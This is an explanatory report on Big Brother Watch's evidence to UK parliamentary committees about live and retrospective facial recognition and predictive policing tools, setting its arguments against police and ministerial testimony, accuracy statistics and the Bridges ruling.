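# Big Brother Watch's evidence to parliamentary inquiries on police technology

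## Big Brother Watch, parliamentary committees and the police technologies in dispute

Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties group that campaigns against surveillance by the state and by companies. It told one parliamentary committee that it was founded in 2009, and it has since given evidence to several committees on the tools police use to identify people and to predict crime. That evidence centres on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software immediately compares them with a watchlist of face images of people the police want to find. The group argues that police adopted such tools without clear authority from Parliament, and it has asked for a legal ban on live facial recognition, though a committee could accept that argument and still reject a ban.

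Big Brother Watch's *Our team* lists seven staff. Two of its four board members sit in Parliament: Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, and Sir David Davis, a Conservative MP and former shadow home secretary. The group describes itself as non-partisan and says it works "in parliament, the media, and the courts if we have to". It also runs investigations, often through transparency requests to public bodies, and draws on them for much of its evidence to committees.

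Big Brother Watch's main witness has been its director, Silkie Carlo. She joined from Liberty, an older civil liberties organisation, where she led work on technology and human rights. She had earlier worked for the legal defence fund of Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents on mass surveillance. When she appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights (hereafter the Human Rights Committee) in October 2025, the chair introduced her as "no stranger" to it, according to the transcript of the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

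### How a committee inquiry works

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs, peers, or both that Parliament appoints to examine a subject or a department. Ministers and others on the government payroll may not sit on them. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, most Commons committees follow the work of a single department, while Lords committees cover broader subjects. The Human Rights Committee has members from both Houses.

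Inquiries have no fixed template, but *Select committees*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the usual order. The committee publishes terms of reference and invites anyone to send written evidence. It then questions some of those people, and sometimes others, in person. Finally, it publishes a report with recommendations, and the government replies.

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee (hereafter the Lords committee) opened its inquiry *New technologies and the application of the law* on 26 May 2021. It first questioned academics on how algorithms work, to get a grounding in the subject, and then called for written evidence from the public on 22 July, with a deadline of 5 September. The call was much broader than facial recognition. The committee's *Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement* (2021) covered any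 advanced algorithm that helps to "discover, deter, rehabilitate, or punish" people who break the law in England and Wales. The committee asked what such tools should be for, whether their results were reliable, who should answer for them, and how the public could find out about their purchase and use.

The committee sent the call to more than 300 people and organisations. It received 55 written submissions and heard 20 witnesses, according to *The inquiry and the Committee's work* in its final report. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar, assisted the committee throughout as a specialist adviser.

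At an oral hearing, committee members question a panel of witnesses, normally in public, and Parliament publishes a transcript. Carlo appeared on 12 October 2021. The notice for that session, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), lists her with a law professor from Birmingham and the director of the Prison Reform Trust, a charity. A week later the committee heard from a former deputy chief constable of Dorset Police, an Oxford academic and the founder of a technology company. Police and suppliers sometimes share a panel. At another Lords hearing, according to UK Parliament's transcript, the witnesses included officers from South Wales Police and from the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, together with an executive of NEC Software Solutions, which supplies both forces with live facial recognition software. Campaigners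 are thus one of several kinds of witness, and often the only one with no operational knowledge of the system under discussion.

Committees can call for witnesses and papers, but they cannot compel ministers to attend and have little means of enforcing a summons against anyone else. They rely mostly on goodwill and on the embarrassment of a refusal. The Institute for Government notes that chairs usually try to get every member to endorse a report, because a unanimous report carries more weight across parties. This probably favours proposals that members with different views of the police can all support, such as a call for clearer law rather than a ban.

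The government has undertaken to reply to committee reports within two months where possible, but it often takes longer. The Lords committee published its report on 30 March 2022 and the government's response twelve weeks later, on 23 June. Its chair, Baroness Hamwee, then wrote to the Home Secretary about the response. Committees do much of their work through such letters, and a short inquiry may end in a letter to a minister instead of a full report.

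The government does not have to follow a committee's recommendations. An article from Hodder Education, an educational publisher, describes this as the most significant criticism of departmental committees in the Commons, and Lords committees have no greater power. When peers debated the Lords committee's report in November 2022, the minister said the government was "not presently persuaded by the overall recommendations" (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Rules*, 2022). Committees can, however, put evidence on the public record and make ministers answer it in writing.

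### Live facial recognition, from camera to police stop

An operation begins with the watchlist. According to *UK police facial recognition*, a guide from the trade publication Computer Weekly, most of the images on it are custody photographs, which police take of people they have arrested, and a single deployment may use thousands of them. Senior officers told peers in December 2023 that they choose images by category of crime rather than by intelligence about particular individuals. A watchlist can also include people who are not suspected of a crime, such as those reported missing.

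Officers then set up cameras on a busy street, usually on top of a marked van. The Met has also tried fixing them to lampposts, with staff watching the feed remotely and officers waiting nearby.

The software first tries to find the face of each person who walks past, and it may fail if the image is blurred or the light is poor. It then turns the face into a numerical code. In *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, the face recognition specialists Noyes and Moreton told the Lords inquiry that the features behind this code are unlikely to be ones a person would look for, such as the eyes or nose. Modern systems learn which features best tell people apart, typically from millions of labelled photographs. The software compares the code with that of every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

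The system compares a passer-by with each image on the watchlist and raises an alert if the highest similarity score reaches a threshold that the police can set. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people police are looking for, but also produces more false alerts, in which the system matches a passer-by to the wrong person. Suppliers recommend a threshold, but Noyes and Moreton advised forces to test it themselves on images like those they use in practice, since a supplier's test photographs may be much clearer than a picture from the street.

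Officers at the scene receive an alert, compare the two faces and, if they think the match is good, stop the person and try to establish who it is. People tend to overestimate how reliably they can compare faces. Noyes and Moreton cited research in which participants comparing photographs of strangers, taken on the same day, were wrong about a fifth of the time on average. When they wrote in September 2021, the UK had no national training or qualification requirement for people who operate these systems.

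In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station after a false facial recognition alert and said he was a wanted man. He refused to give fingerprints, and they let him go after about half an hour, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport. The journalist Vickers reports the case in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* and adds that the system typically deletes a face in less than a second if there is no match. Supporters of the technology see that deletion as a safeguard, but critics consider the scan itself an intrusion because it subjects everyone on the street to an identity check they have given the police no reason to make.

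During a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. If such a system wrongly matched only one passer-by in 10,000, a crowd of that size would still produce 47 false alerts. The same results can therefore look much less precise when measured against the people police stopped than against everyone scanned.

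### Retrospective and phone-based matching

Retrospective facial recognition starts from an existing image, such as a still from a shop's security camera after a burglary. Software compares the face with a database and returns a list of candidates, for instance the fifty with the highest scores. An investigator reviews the list and treats any plausible match as a lead. This use is older and more common than live facial recognition. The Met could search its own custody photographs this way from 2008, and the Police National Database, which forces across the country share, gained the same function in 2013. Live cameras operate in the open, but an officer can run a retrospective search at a desk without the person in the picture learning of it.

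The newest kind of facial recognition runs on officers' phones and is known to police as operator-initiated or officer-initiated facial recognition. An officer photographs someone in the street, and an app checks the picture against a set of known faces almost immediately. One witness told a committee that it sits "somewhere between" retrospective and live facial recognition (UK Parliament transcript). The officer chooses one person to check, whereas a live system checks everyone who passes. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) says its main purpose is to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are. POST lists South Wales and Gwent as the forces using it and says the Met is trialling it. Privacy International (2026) reported in November that the Met's trial involves 100 officers and will last six months. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that people who have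 broken no law do not generally have to identify themselves to the police, and that the app in effect removes that choice.

### Risk scores and crime prediction

Facial recognition looks for people whose pictures the police already hold, while prediction tools estimate what someone may do or where a crime may happen. A program that scores reoffending risk examines past police records of people whose later conduct is known, finds which details tended to go with further offences, and uses those details to rate a new person. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, built one called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which estimated how likely someone was to commit a violent or non-violent offence within the next two years. Carlo told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the force scored people before deciding whether to prosecute them or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme.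 Her group's investigation had found that postcode carried significant weight in the result, so two people with similar records could receive different scores because of where they lived.

A place-based tool uses the times and locations of recorded crimes to score and rank areas by the amount of crime it expects in each, which helps commanders decide where to send patrols. Its weakness is that the records include only crime that police found or heard about. An area with many patrols will tend to produce more records, which raise its score and bring more patrols. *End Pre-Crime*, a campaign page from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, makes this case against the tools, arguing that they direct still more suspicion at communities that police already watch closely.

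### The start of police use

Computer Weekly names the Met as the first force to deploy live facial recognition, at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. In evidence to a committee, Big Brother Watch described an earlier trial at the 2015 Download music festival, where Leicestershire Police checked festival-goers' faces against a Europe-wide criminal database. The carnival deployment was the first of ten trials by the Met. South Wales Police began using the technology at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and at first used it far more than the Met did. In January 2020 the Met announced that it would move from trials to operational use.

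When the Lords inquiry opened in May 2021, police had been using live facial recognition for almost five years, and the Court of Appeal had ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police's past use was unlawful. No statute dealt specifically with the technology. Forces relied on their common law powers to prevent and detect crime, and on general legislation on data protection, equality, human rights and police evidence. The Met called this combination "a multi-layered legal structure". UK Government ministers called it a "patchwork" in a later consultation on replacing it, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

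## What Big Brother Watch asked Parliament to do

Big Brother Watch asked for more scrutiny and clearer law on surveillance technology for several years before it asked the Lords committee for a ban. Its then director, Emma Carr, said little about the police when she appeared before MPs in November 2014. According to the transcript of the Science and Technology Committee's *Current and future uses of biometric data and technologies* (2014), she talked mainly about consent and about schools, 40% of which had biometric systems for purposes such as registration and library loans. She wanted organisations to establish why they needed such a system before installing it, and prison sentences for the worst misuse of personal data.

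The group wrote at more length about police technology in an undated submission to a Commons inquiry, almost certainly the Home Affairs Committee's *Policing for the future* (2017), which ran from 5 January to 3 May that year. Big Brother Watch lists evidence to an inquiry of that name among its publications, and the newest source the submission cites is a news report of 19 January 2017. Carlo was still at Liberty and represented it that November at a hearing for the Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017).

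In the 2017 submission, Big Brother Watch accepted that policing had to modernise and favoured "limited and proportionate use" of drones and body-worn cameras. It wanted police to try out each new tool, with public and parliamentary debate, before adopting it permanently. It criticised forces for their secrecy about facial recognition but did not ask MPs to ban the technology.

Big Brother Watch's main warning was about cameras that read number plates. Police first used them against Northern Irish terrorism in the 1980s and 1990s, and later put them on all major roads. By the time of the submission, the national database held about 30 billion images and was growing by at least 30 million a day. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an official watchdog, had pointed out that no statute authorised it. The group thought an early debate and a clear law could have prevented this, and it feared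 that police were repeating the mistake with facial recognition.

Big Brother Watch considered body-worn cameras the best example of how to introduce a technology, because forces had consulted widely and the Met had published details of how it would use them. But it thought the evidence for them was confused, citing a London trial in which the cameras had no effect on the number or quality of stop and searches, or on arrests for violent crime. The group was already asking both whether a tool worked and whether Parliament had approved it.

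By 2019 Big Brother Watch had hardened its position. In the group's *MPs call for halt to police's use of live facial recognition* (2019), its legal and policy officer, Griff Ferris, welcomed "an overwhelming call for a moratorium" and threatened to take the police and the Home Secretary to court if they did not act. That November, the group and Open Rights Group made a joint submission to a Scottish Parliament inquiry (Rice, 2019, *Joint Submission with Big Brother Watch to Justice Sub-Committee on Policing*). They argued that live facial recognition would break with the principle of policing by consent, according to Open Rights Group's *Police Scotland reject facial recognition technology*.

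Ferris then gave oral evidence in Edinburgh on 5 December. Big Brother Watch's *Scottish Parliament evidence session on police facial recognition* (2019) summarises his case that live facial recognition is incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and free association. If he is right, better rules cannot make the technology compatible with those rights, so his argument leads to a prohibition rather than a moratorium.

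### The requests of 2021

Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, a long submission to the Lords inquiry, covers facial recognition, crime prediction and the searching of phones for evidence. It ends with seven proposed principles, three of which are bans. One would ban "live and retroactive facial recognition surveillance", and another would ban predictive policing systems that could reinforce discrimination. The third would ban indiscriminate data collection and the use of AI in sensitive investigations, for instance to search the phone of someone who has reported a sexual offence.

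At the hearing on 12 October 2021, Baroness Chakrabarti, who had worked with Carlo at Liberty, said she understood the group to want a ban on both live and retrospective facial recognition, and asked whether any use would be acceptable. The written list supports her reading, but Carlo's answer was narrower. According to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's transcript, Carlo asked for an immediate ban in law on live use and only "an urgent moratorium" on retrospective use. Comparing retrospective use to DNA, she said nobody would accept the police collecting everyone's DNA all the time, but she could imagine retrospective matching being useful when investigators had a clip from the scene of a serious crime and no other way to identify the suspect.

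Baroness Hallett, a former judge, then pointed out that courts had convicted people of serious crimes with the help of facial recognition evidence. Carlo replied by narrowing the moratorium further. She did not object in principle to police comparing one image of a suspect with their custody photographs, as they had done for years. But she wanted legislation to govern the practice, and said that several hundred thousand of the 20 million photographs were held unlawfully. She was concerned about newer systems that could run whole recordings against potentially any database. Four forces (Hampshire, Humberside, North Wales and South Yorkshire) were testing software of this kind, which could search footage from body-worn cameras.

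Carlo asked peers to prohibit the open use of live facial recognition in public places, but she also excluded some live uses from that request. When Lord Ricketts, a former senior diplomat, raised the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, she said that national security raised different issues and that the intelligence agencies might already have legal powers to use facial recognition. She also excluded airports, where she thought completely different rules should apply. She made no exception for finding missing people, saying that scanning millions of faces across a city to find people who may not want to be found would be disproportionate "on any account".

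Carlo gave two reasons for a ban. When the chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked whether she opposed live use altogether or only until there was regulation, Carlo replied that she could not envisage any form of it that respected the right to a private life. She also told peers that, even if some of them thought it had a future, Parliament should ban it now and let its supporters make their case afterwards. Someone who accepted only the second reason would want police to stop until they had justified the technology, which in practice comes close to a moratorium.

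Her other requests concerned how public bodies acquire and disclose algorithms. She supported a central register of every algorithm in the public sector, so that people could at least find out where officials were using them. Karen Yeung, the Birmingham law professor on the same panel, had just explained that researchers often could not find out which tools existed or what data went into them. Carlo wanted the register to include equality impact assessments, which consider how a public body's policy may affect groups such as women or ethnic minorities. She did not think these assessments were enough, since a force could identify a discriminatory effect and deploy the tool without eliminating it.

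She said she understood that NEC, which supplied the live system, had approached police forces itself and at first provided the technology at little or no cost, so forces had started with an available product rather than a problem they needed to solve. She asked for much stricter rules on buying such tools but admitted she had no expertise in how they should work.

Big Brother Watch also asked for mandatory bias testing and two changes to the Data Protection Act 2018. The Act gives people some protection against decisions made purely by a computer, but that protection may not apply if an official merely ticks a box to accept the computer's decision. The group wanted the Act to treat a decision as automated whenever it lacked meaningful human input, and to forbid purely automated decisions that affect human rights.

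### The argument for a ban

Carlo's main argument was about proportionality, a human rights test that weighs an intrusion against what it achieves. She told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that in four or five years the Met had made eleven true matches, and that 93% of its alerts had been false. That works out to about 150 false alerts. Police had scanned tens if not hundreds of thousands of people to get those matches. She argued that they had also damaged trust by returning repeatedly to the Notting Hill Carnival and to Newham, which she described as London's most diverse borough.

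The 93% is a share of alerts, not of the people who walked past. Big Brother Watch blurred this distinction in its written evidence when it described cameras "misidentifying innocent people up to 98% of the time".

Yeung gave peers a figure of nine or ten arrests from 500,000 scanned faces. Carlo explained that the number of arrests was lower than her number of matches because some people on the watchlists were not wanted for arrest. For a deployment on Remembrance Sunday, the Met had used a list from the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a unit that assesses people with obsessive interests in public figures. Carlo said the list consisted essentially of people with mental health problems whom nobody suspected of a crime. She added that South Wales Police had put protesters on watchlists for intelligence purposes. This part of her case does not depend on accuracy, because a better algorithm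 would only find more of the people on such a list.

Carlo described in most detail a case she had seen herself. In February 2019, in Romford, east London, a live system wrongly matched a 14-year-old black boy walking down the street in his school uniform. Four plain-clothes officers pulled him into a side street and held him against a wall. They asked for his identification, which he was too young to have, and checked his fingerprints. According to the written evidence, they released him after ten minutes. Carlo said the case had convinced her more than any other that a ban was urgent. Officers are supposed to look at each alert critically before they act on it, but she thought the system's suggestion strongly influenced them.

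Carlo also doubted that live cameras could catch the people police most wanted. At one early deployment, officers had hidden the van behind corrugated iron while describing the operation as overt, but by February 2020 they were putting up signs and handing out leaflets to try to comply with the law. A fugitive who saw a sign could take another street, and the signs might also lead someone on the way to a protest to go home. Carlo preferred to give police the money and staff to go out and find dangerous offenders.

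This is a good argument against relying on the cameras, but a weaker one against using them at all. Even the Met's few true matches show that some wanted people miss the signs or ignore them. Her stronger argument was that police had to scan so many people for so few true matches.

### Durham's risk scores

The group's best-documented example was HART, Durham police's tool for predicting reoffending. Big Brother Watch investigated the tool and explained in its written evidence how it worked. HART's developers used records of about 104,000 custody events over five years to build 509 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions. The tool combined the trees' results to rate a suspect's risk as low, moderate or high. People rated moderate could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and, if they completed it, avoid a criminal conviction.

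HART used 34 pieces of information about each suspect, 29 of them about past offending. The other five were age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports on the person and two kinds of postcode data. One set of postcode data came from Mosaic, a marketing product that the data company Experian built from information such as census returns, ethnicity, exam results and benefit claims. Mosaic sorted households into types with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Experian described "Crowded Kaleidoscope" households as multicultural families in cramped flats, with typical names such as Abdi and Asha. Durham Constabulary had paid £25,913 for the data.

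Big Brother Watch argued that HART's use of postcodes was discriminatory, because it judged suspects partly by generalisations about their neighbours. HART's developers had acknowledged that the postcode variables could create the same kind of feedback loop as tools that rank areas by expected crime. They had also designed HART to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, so some people would be prosecuted when a more accurate score might have prevented it.

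The group published its findings on 6 April 2018 and called on the force to remove the Mosaic data, which it did on 24 April. Carlo used the example again in her October 2025 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but the written evidence only modestly supports her claim that postcode weighed heavily in the score. One of the academics behind HART had told the group in conversation that Mosaic was among the strongest predictors, but the group itself noted that no public data confirmed this. Carlo did not tell the committee that Durham had dropped Mosaic seven years earlier, or repeat what she had told peers in 2021, that officers using HART seemed to exercise their own judgment. The example still illustrates well how marketing data can enter a criminal justice decision, but it is much weaker evidence of how Durham decides whom to prosecute today.

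The most ambitious of several similar tools covered in the written evidence was the National Data Analytics Solution, which West Midlands Police was developing with other forces to predict serious violence. One of its models was designed to identify people likely to draw others into crime. Its predictors included how often police had stopped and searched someone, and how many offences that person's associates had committed. Big Brother Watch objected that black people in the area were five times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched, and that inspectors had found that the force failed to record more than 16,600 violent crimes a year. A model trained on such records would reflect what the police did more than who was violent.

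### What had changed by October 2025

Four years after the Lords hearing, Afzal Khan, a member of the Human Rights Committee, asked Carlo whether the errors in facial recognition might disappear as the technology improved. She replied, "I do not think that accuracy is the central issue", and conceded that the Met's algorithm had "got a lot better" and was making far fewer misidentifications.

The Met had commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the system ran at a certain threshold. Carlo did not concede that this solved the problem of bias. She objected that the trial was small, and that with constant use across the country even a slight error rate could soon affect tens of thousands of people.

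She now objected mainly to the scanning itself. She estimated from police figures that forces had already scanned about 3 million faces that year, and that less than 0.1 per cent of the scans had led to an arrest. She asked the committee to imagine a police officer at Westminster station taking a fingerprint from every passenger and promising to throw it away afterwards. She thought few people would accept that. In her view, a face scan was just as intrusive despite being quick, and its speed made things worse because it let police check enormous numbers of people.

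This argument does not depend on the error rate. Carlo also made it in 2021, when she said that no form of live use in public could respect privacy, but her case then relied heavily on false alerts. Her new figures also helped her opponents. A tenth of one per cent of 3 million is 3,000, and even a fraction of that number of arrests would be a very different record from eleven matches in four or five years. By 2025 it was harder to argue that the police gained almost nothing, and more of the case rested on how serious an intrusion each scan is.

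Her complaint about the law had hardly changed since the group's 2017 submission. She said police had no clear guidelines and had to make up their own policies, while small campaign groups feared becoming "the regulators of last resort" by taking forces to court. She also told the committee the passport and immigration databases had become "mass facial recognition databases", extending her earlier warning about retrospective searches. She argued that the Data (Use and Access) Act had weakened protections against automated decisions, the opposite of what the group had asked for in 2021.

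When the committee asked each witness for one or two recommendations, Carlo asked for "something like an EU-style AI Act or a digital Bill of rights" rather than repeating the call for a separate ban on live facial recognition. Such a law would regulate AI according to its risks and rule out some uses. Big Brother Watch had already coordinated a letter in July 2024 urging ministers to learn from European regulation of biometric surveillance, as reported in Statewatch's *UK call for serious meaningful protection from police facial recognition technology*. A separate letter asked the Scottish government to stop Police Scotland's plans to use live facial recognition.

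Asking for a general AI law did not mean that the group had given up on a ban. The Human Rights Committee was examining AI as a whole, from benefit checks to liver transplants, so a general law was a natural request. Carlo also reminded members that 130 human rights groups had called for police to stop using live facial recognition. But she did not specify where the red lines should fall, and the EU's Act allows police to use live facial recognition in some circumstances. A British law on the same model could therefore give the group much of the regulation it wanted while still allowing some police use of live facial recognition, which it had asked peers to prohibit.

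## The case for regulated use, and the facts in dispute

Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, gave evidence to the Lords inquiry in January 2022, three months after Carlo had asked peers for a ban. He told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that existing laws contained the principles that mattered, such as proportionality. He thought that technology was changing too fast for Parliament to pass a law about each new tool, and that detailed rules might stifle innovation.

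Malthouse preferred to let chief constables experiment and drop whatever did not work. He thought guidelines and certification could come later, as they had for speed cameras. Those cameras caused outrage at first, and experts disputed their accuracy in court, but people came to accept them. He expected courts to test facial recognition in the same way. When the chair suggested a moratorium on any tool until it met scientific standards, Malthouse said he would have to think about it, but he feared having to deal with new requests every day.

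Malthouse's reliance on the courts is the weak point in this argument. A defendant's expert can examine the software at a criminal trial, but a passer-by whom police stop after a false alert and then release never has a trial, and would have to complain or sue. Malthouse acknowledged that people can trust technology too much, and mentioned the Post Office workers who went to prison because others believed a computer system could not be wrong.

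Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, made a more practical case in evidence for the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023). The previous Thursday, her force had used the cameras in Croydon, which had London's highest murder rate that year. Officers arrested seven people, including one wanted on suspicion of rape and burglary and another due back in prison for robbery. Chiswick said police could not have found these people otherwise. She said an officer might see pictures of 100 wanted people at a morning briefing and could not possibly remember them all. The software, she said, improved the chance of spotting one in a crowd, and the officer then decided what to do.

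Mark Travis, temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police, put more weight on prevention. His force had used the cameras at three large events in Cardiff's main stadium that summer, partly to deter people who might go there to harm others. An officer ranked assistant chief constable or higher had to approve each deployment, while the Met required a superintendent. Travis said a match was not enough to arrest anyone and that officers began with an ordinary conversation.

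Both forces described the intrusion on everyone else as slight. The software deletes unmatched faces and pixelates them so that the officers in the van cannot see them. Chiswick added that between 60% and 80% of people in surveys supported police use of the technology.

### Objections from committee members

Several committee members had put similar points to Carlo. Baroness Hallett told her at the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the seriousness of a crime should count when deciding whether facial recognition is proportionate. Lord Ricketts was uncomfortable with outright bans because exceptional cases come up. He recalled that investigators had traced the Salisbury poisoning suspects from Gatwick Airport to Salisbury and back, using, he thought, footage from public cameras. In reply, Carlo narrowed her request. She accepted some use of single images from crime scenes and set national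 security aside. She could have added that both examples involve footage examined after a crime. They are good arguments against a complete ban on retrospective searches, but they do not show that police need to scan crowds live.

Baroness Shackleton asked how Carlo took into account people who decide not to commit a crime because they know about the cameras, though she admitted there could be no statistics on them. Carlo replied that the cameras also deter people from going to protests. She described a man in south Wales, trying to move on from an old conviction, whom police detained in a pub on a date after the system flagged him. Neither could say how large either effect was. Chiswick later claimed a deterrent effect at the King's coronation in 2023, where the Met had announced the cameras in advance, but she gave no measurement.

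Baroness Shackleton also wondered whether the real problem was what police did with a match. She suggested making officers apply to a judge or go to the most senior officer before pursuing the person. Carlo said this would put police back where they started, since they were already looking for the people on the list. Carlo was right about the practical difficulty. Paul Roberts of NEC, which supplies the software, told peers in 2023 that a person disappears into the crowd soon after passing the camera. But a judge could approve a deployment before it began.

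In October 2025, Lord Sewell of Sanderstead asked Carlo at the Joint Committee on Human Rights why human rights groups did not argue for more AI. He said police already used profiling to look for the perpetrators of knife crime, and that an accurate system would be better than an officer's instinct. Carlo said it would be "fantastic" if technology could improve policing, but that accuracy was not her main concern. This did not really answer him, because if cameras led police to stop fewer innocent black men, that would be a human rights gain to set against the loss of privacy.

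### How many alerts are false

Much of the argument over results comes from dividing the same number of errors by different totals. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces and produce 100 alerts, 93 of them false. Then 93% of the alerts are false, but the system has wrongly flagged only 0.093% of the faces, or about one in 1,075. The first percentage is high because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist, so even rare errors outnumber the true matches. If the system had made the same 93 errors but correctly matched 93 people instead of seven, half the alerts would have been false.

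Police can therefore meet a strict-sounding standard while most of their alerts are wrong. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) quotes a South Wales Police document that sets a limit of one false alert in 1,000. If that meant one per 1,000 faces, the imaginary system above would only just meet it.

Carlo's 2021 figures imply about 150 false alerts. If the Met scanned 500,000 faces in its trials, as the law professor Karen Yeung said, the system wrongly flagged about one face in 3,300. Carlo's estimate of the crowd was vaguer, and with only 100,000 faces the rate would be about one in 700. Either way, most passers-by had little chance of a false alert. But an officer who received an alert had good reason to doubt it, and the 93% is more useful for deciding whether to stop someone.

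Carlo and Yeung also cited an independent review by the University of Essex, which the Met had commissioned. Carlo said the review had found severe accuracy problems and had warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful. Yeung found it informative about how the Met ran them. The Met had looked for real suspects and kept changing its methods between trials, whereas police in Germany and France had tested the technology on volunteers. The Met could count false alerts, but it did not know how many wanted people had walked past unnoticed.

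The dispute continued in May 2023 at a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, said that 81% of the people flagged by live facial recognition were innocent, a figure calculated on the same basis as Carlo's 93%. Chiswick said she did not recognise the figure, and that six deployments that year had produced four true alerts, no false ones and two arrests.

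By that December she could report 26 arrests and two false alerts from 19 deployments. If each arrest followed a true alert, at most about 7% of the alerts were false, almost exactly the reverse of Carlo's figure. Travis said South Wales Police had scanned 819,943 faces in the past year without an error. This was a great reduction in false alerts, though "without an error" did not cover people the system had missed.

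Critics could also point to the small number of arrests reported at the same hearing. South Wales Police had identified only ten people of concern in 2023 and arrested five of them, or one arrest for roughly every 164,000 faces. Yeung said the Met had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, none for a serious crime. Many were for shoplifting or minor drug offences. Chiswick replied that London's watchlists included murderers and rapists as well as prolific shoplifters, whom shops were desperate to catch.

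The latest results, from the six-month Croydon pilot, are much better for the police. The pilot led to 173 arrests, whereas Yeung had reported nine or ten from a similar number of faces. Croydon's arrest rate was also about 60 times that of South Wales in 2023, so where police put the cameras and whom they look for probably matter a great deal. According to SC Media, one Croydon arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The Met plans to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

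The number of people arrested still does not show how many of them police would have caught anyway. Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, asked Chiswick in 2023 how much arrests and convictions had increased against a baseline. She said more arrests were not really the purpose of the tool, and that the Met was still working out how to evaluate its benefits. The best test would compare similar places and days with and without the cameras, using the same number of officers, and follow the arrests through to charges and convictions. It should also count false alerts and the officers' time, which police could have used to look for the same people in other ways.

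### Bias in the software and in its use

Malthouse told peers in 2022 that tests had found no detectable racial bias in the facial recognition algorithm, and his official said the American standards body NIST had run them. Chiswick later said a single NIST test was not enough. The Met and South Wales Police had therefore turned to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for a test closer to police conditions.

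Its principal scientist on the work, Tony Mansfield, described the results to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The laboratory recruited volunteers for the test and added a set of images from the Met far larger than an ordinary watchlist. Because it knew who the volunteers were, it could count how many of them the system missed, which was not possible in the earlier trials on real suspects.

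In live use, the system recognised about 90% of the people it should have. It did best with Asian women and worst with black women, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Mansfield said there was some evidence that false matches at low threshold settings were biased against black men and women combined, but he believed the Met used higher settings. The laboratory expected about one false alert per 6,000 faces for the Met's watchlist sizes.

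The same tests found no errors for any group in retrospective searches or in the phone-based version. But in December 2025, the laboratory's tests of a different algorithm, used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, found that at some settings it wrongly returned black and Asian people more often than white people. Because the algorithms differ, results for the Met's live cameras are weak evidence about bias in searches of the national database, and vice versa.

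Carlo's objection that the 2023 trial was too small has some merit. When errors are rare, a small trial can easily miss a real difference between groups, and Mansfield said nobody could ever show that there was no bias. Carlo's warning that even a slight error rate would soon affect tens of thousands of people is less convincing. At one false alert in 6,000, the 3 million scans she estimated for 2025 would produce 500 false alerts. Reaching 10,000 would take 60 million scans, although that might be plausible if fixed cameras spread across the country.

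Bias can also come from the choice of who goes on a watchlist. Butler asked for the ethnic breakdown of one, and Chiswick said the Met had never made such a breakdown. It chose images by type of crime, deleted each list within 24 hours and saw no policing purpose in keeping it for analysis. Without that breakdown, nobody can properly test Lord Sewell's suggestion that the technology would be fairer than human judgment. Even if the software is equally accurate for every ethnic group, police might still stop black people more often because of who is on the list or where the van is parked. To test this, police would need to record the ethnicity of people on watchlists and of those they stop after true and false alerts. They could then compare the results with stops made without the cameras.

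### What the courts decided

Baroness Hallett told Carlo she thought the Court of Appeal had found facial recognition not disproportionate in the Bridges case. Carlo thought the court had made no judgment on proportionality. Hallett was right. The court said it did not strictly need to consider the question, because it had already found the use unlawful on another ground. It considered it anyway because it had heard full argument, and rejected the claim that the use was disproportionate.

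The case concerned two deployments in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The software had scanned Ed Bridges, the claimant, without matching him to anyone. The appeal succeeded on three of its five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate as a result, and the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex.

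On proportionality, the court agreed with a lower court that police had struck a fair balance. They had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a small area, and nobody was wrongly arrested. Bridges's lawyer argued that the court should count the effect on everyone scanned. The judges answered that the effect on each other person scanned was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that "it is not a question of simple multiplication".

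That is a serious problem for Carlo's argument about millions of scans. But the ruling is narrower than Hallett's summary might suggest. The judges considered two short deployments and one man's complaint, and they said it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone in a challenge to a general policy. The point was also not necessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts, though they would take it seriously.

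Carlo and Shaun Thompson challenged the Met's general policy, but they did not ask the court to decide this question. Police had wrongly stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. The claimants argued that the policy, dated September 2024, still gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

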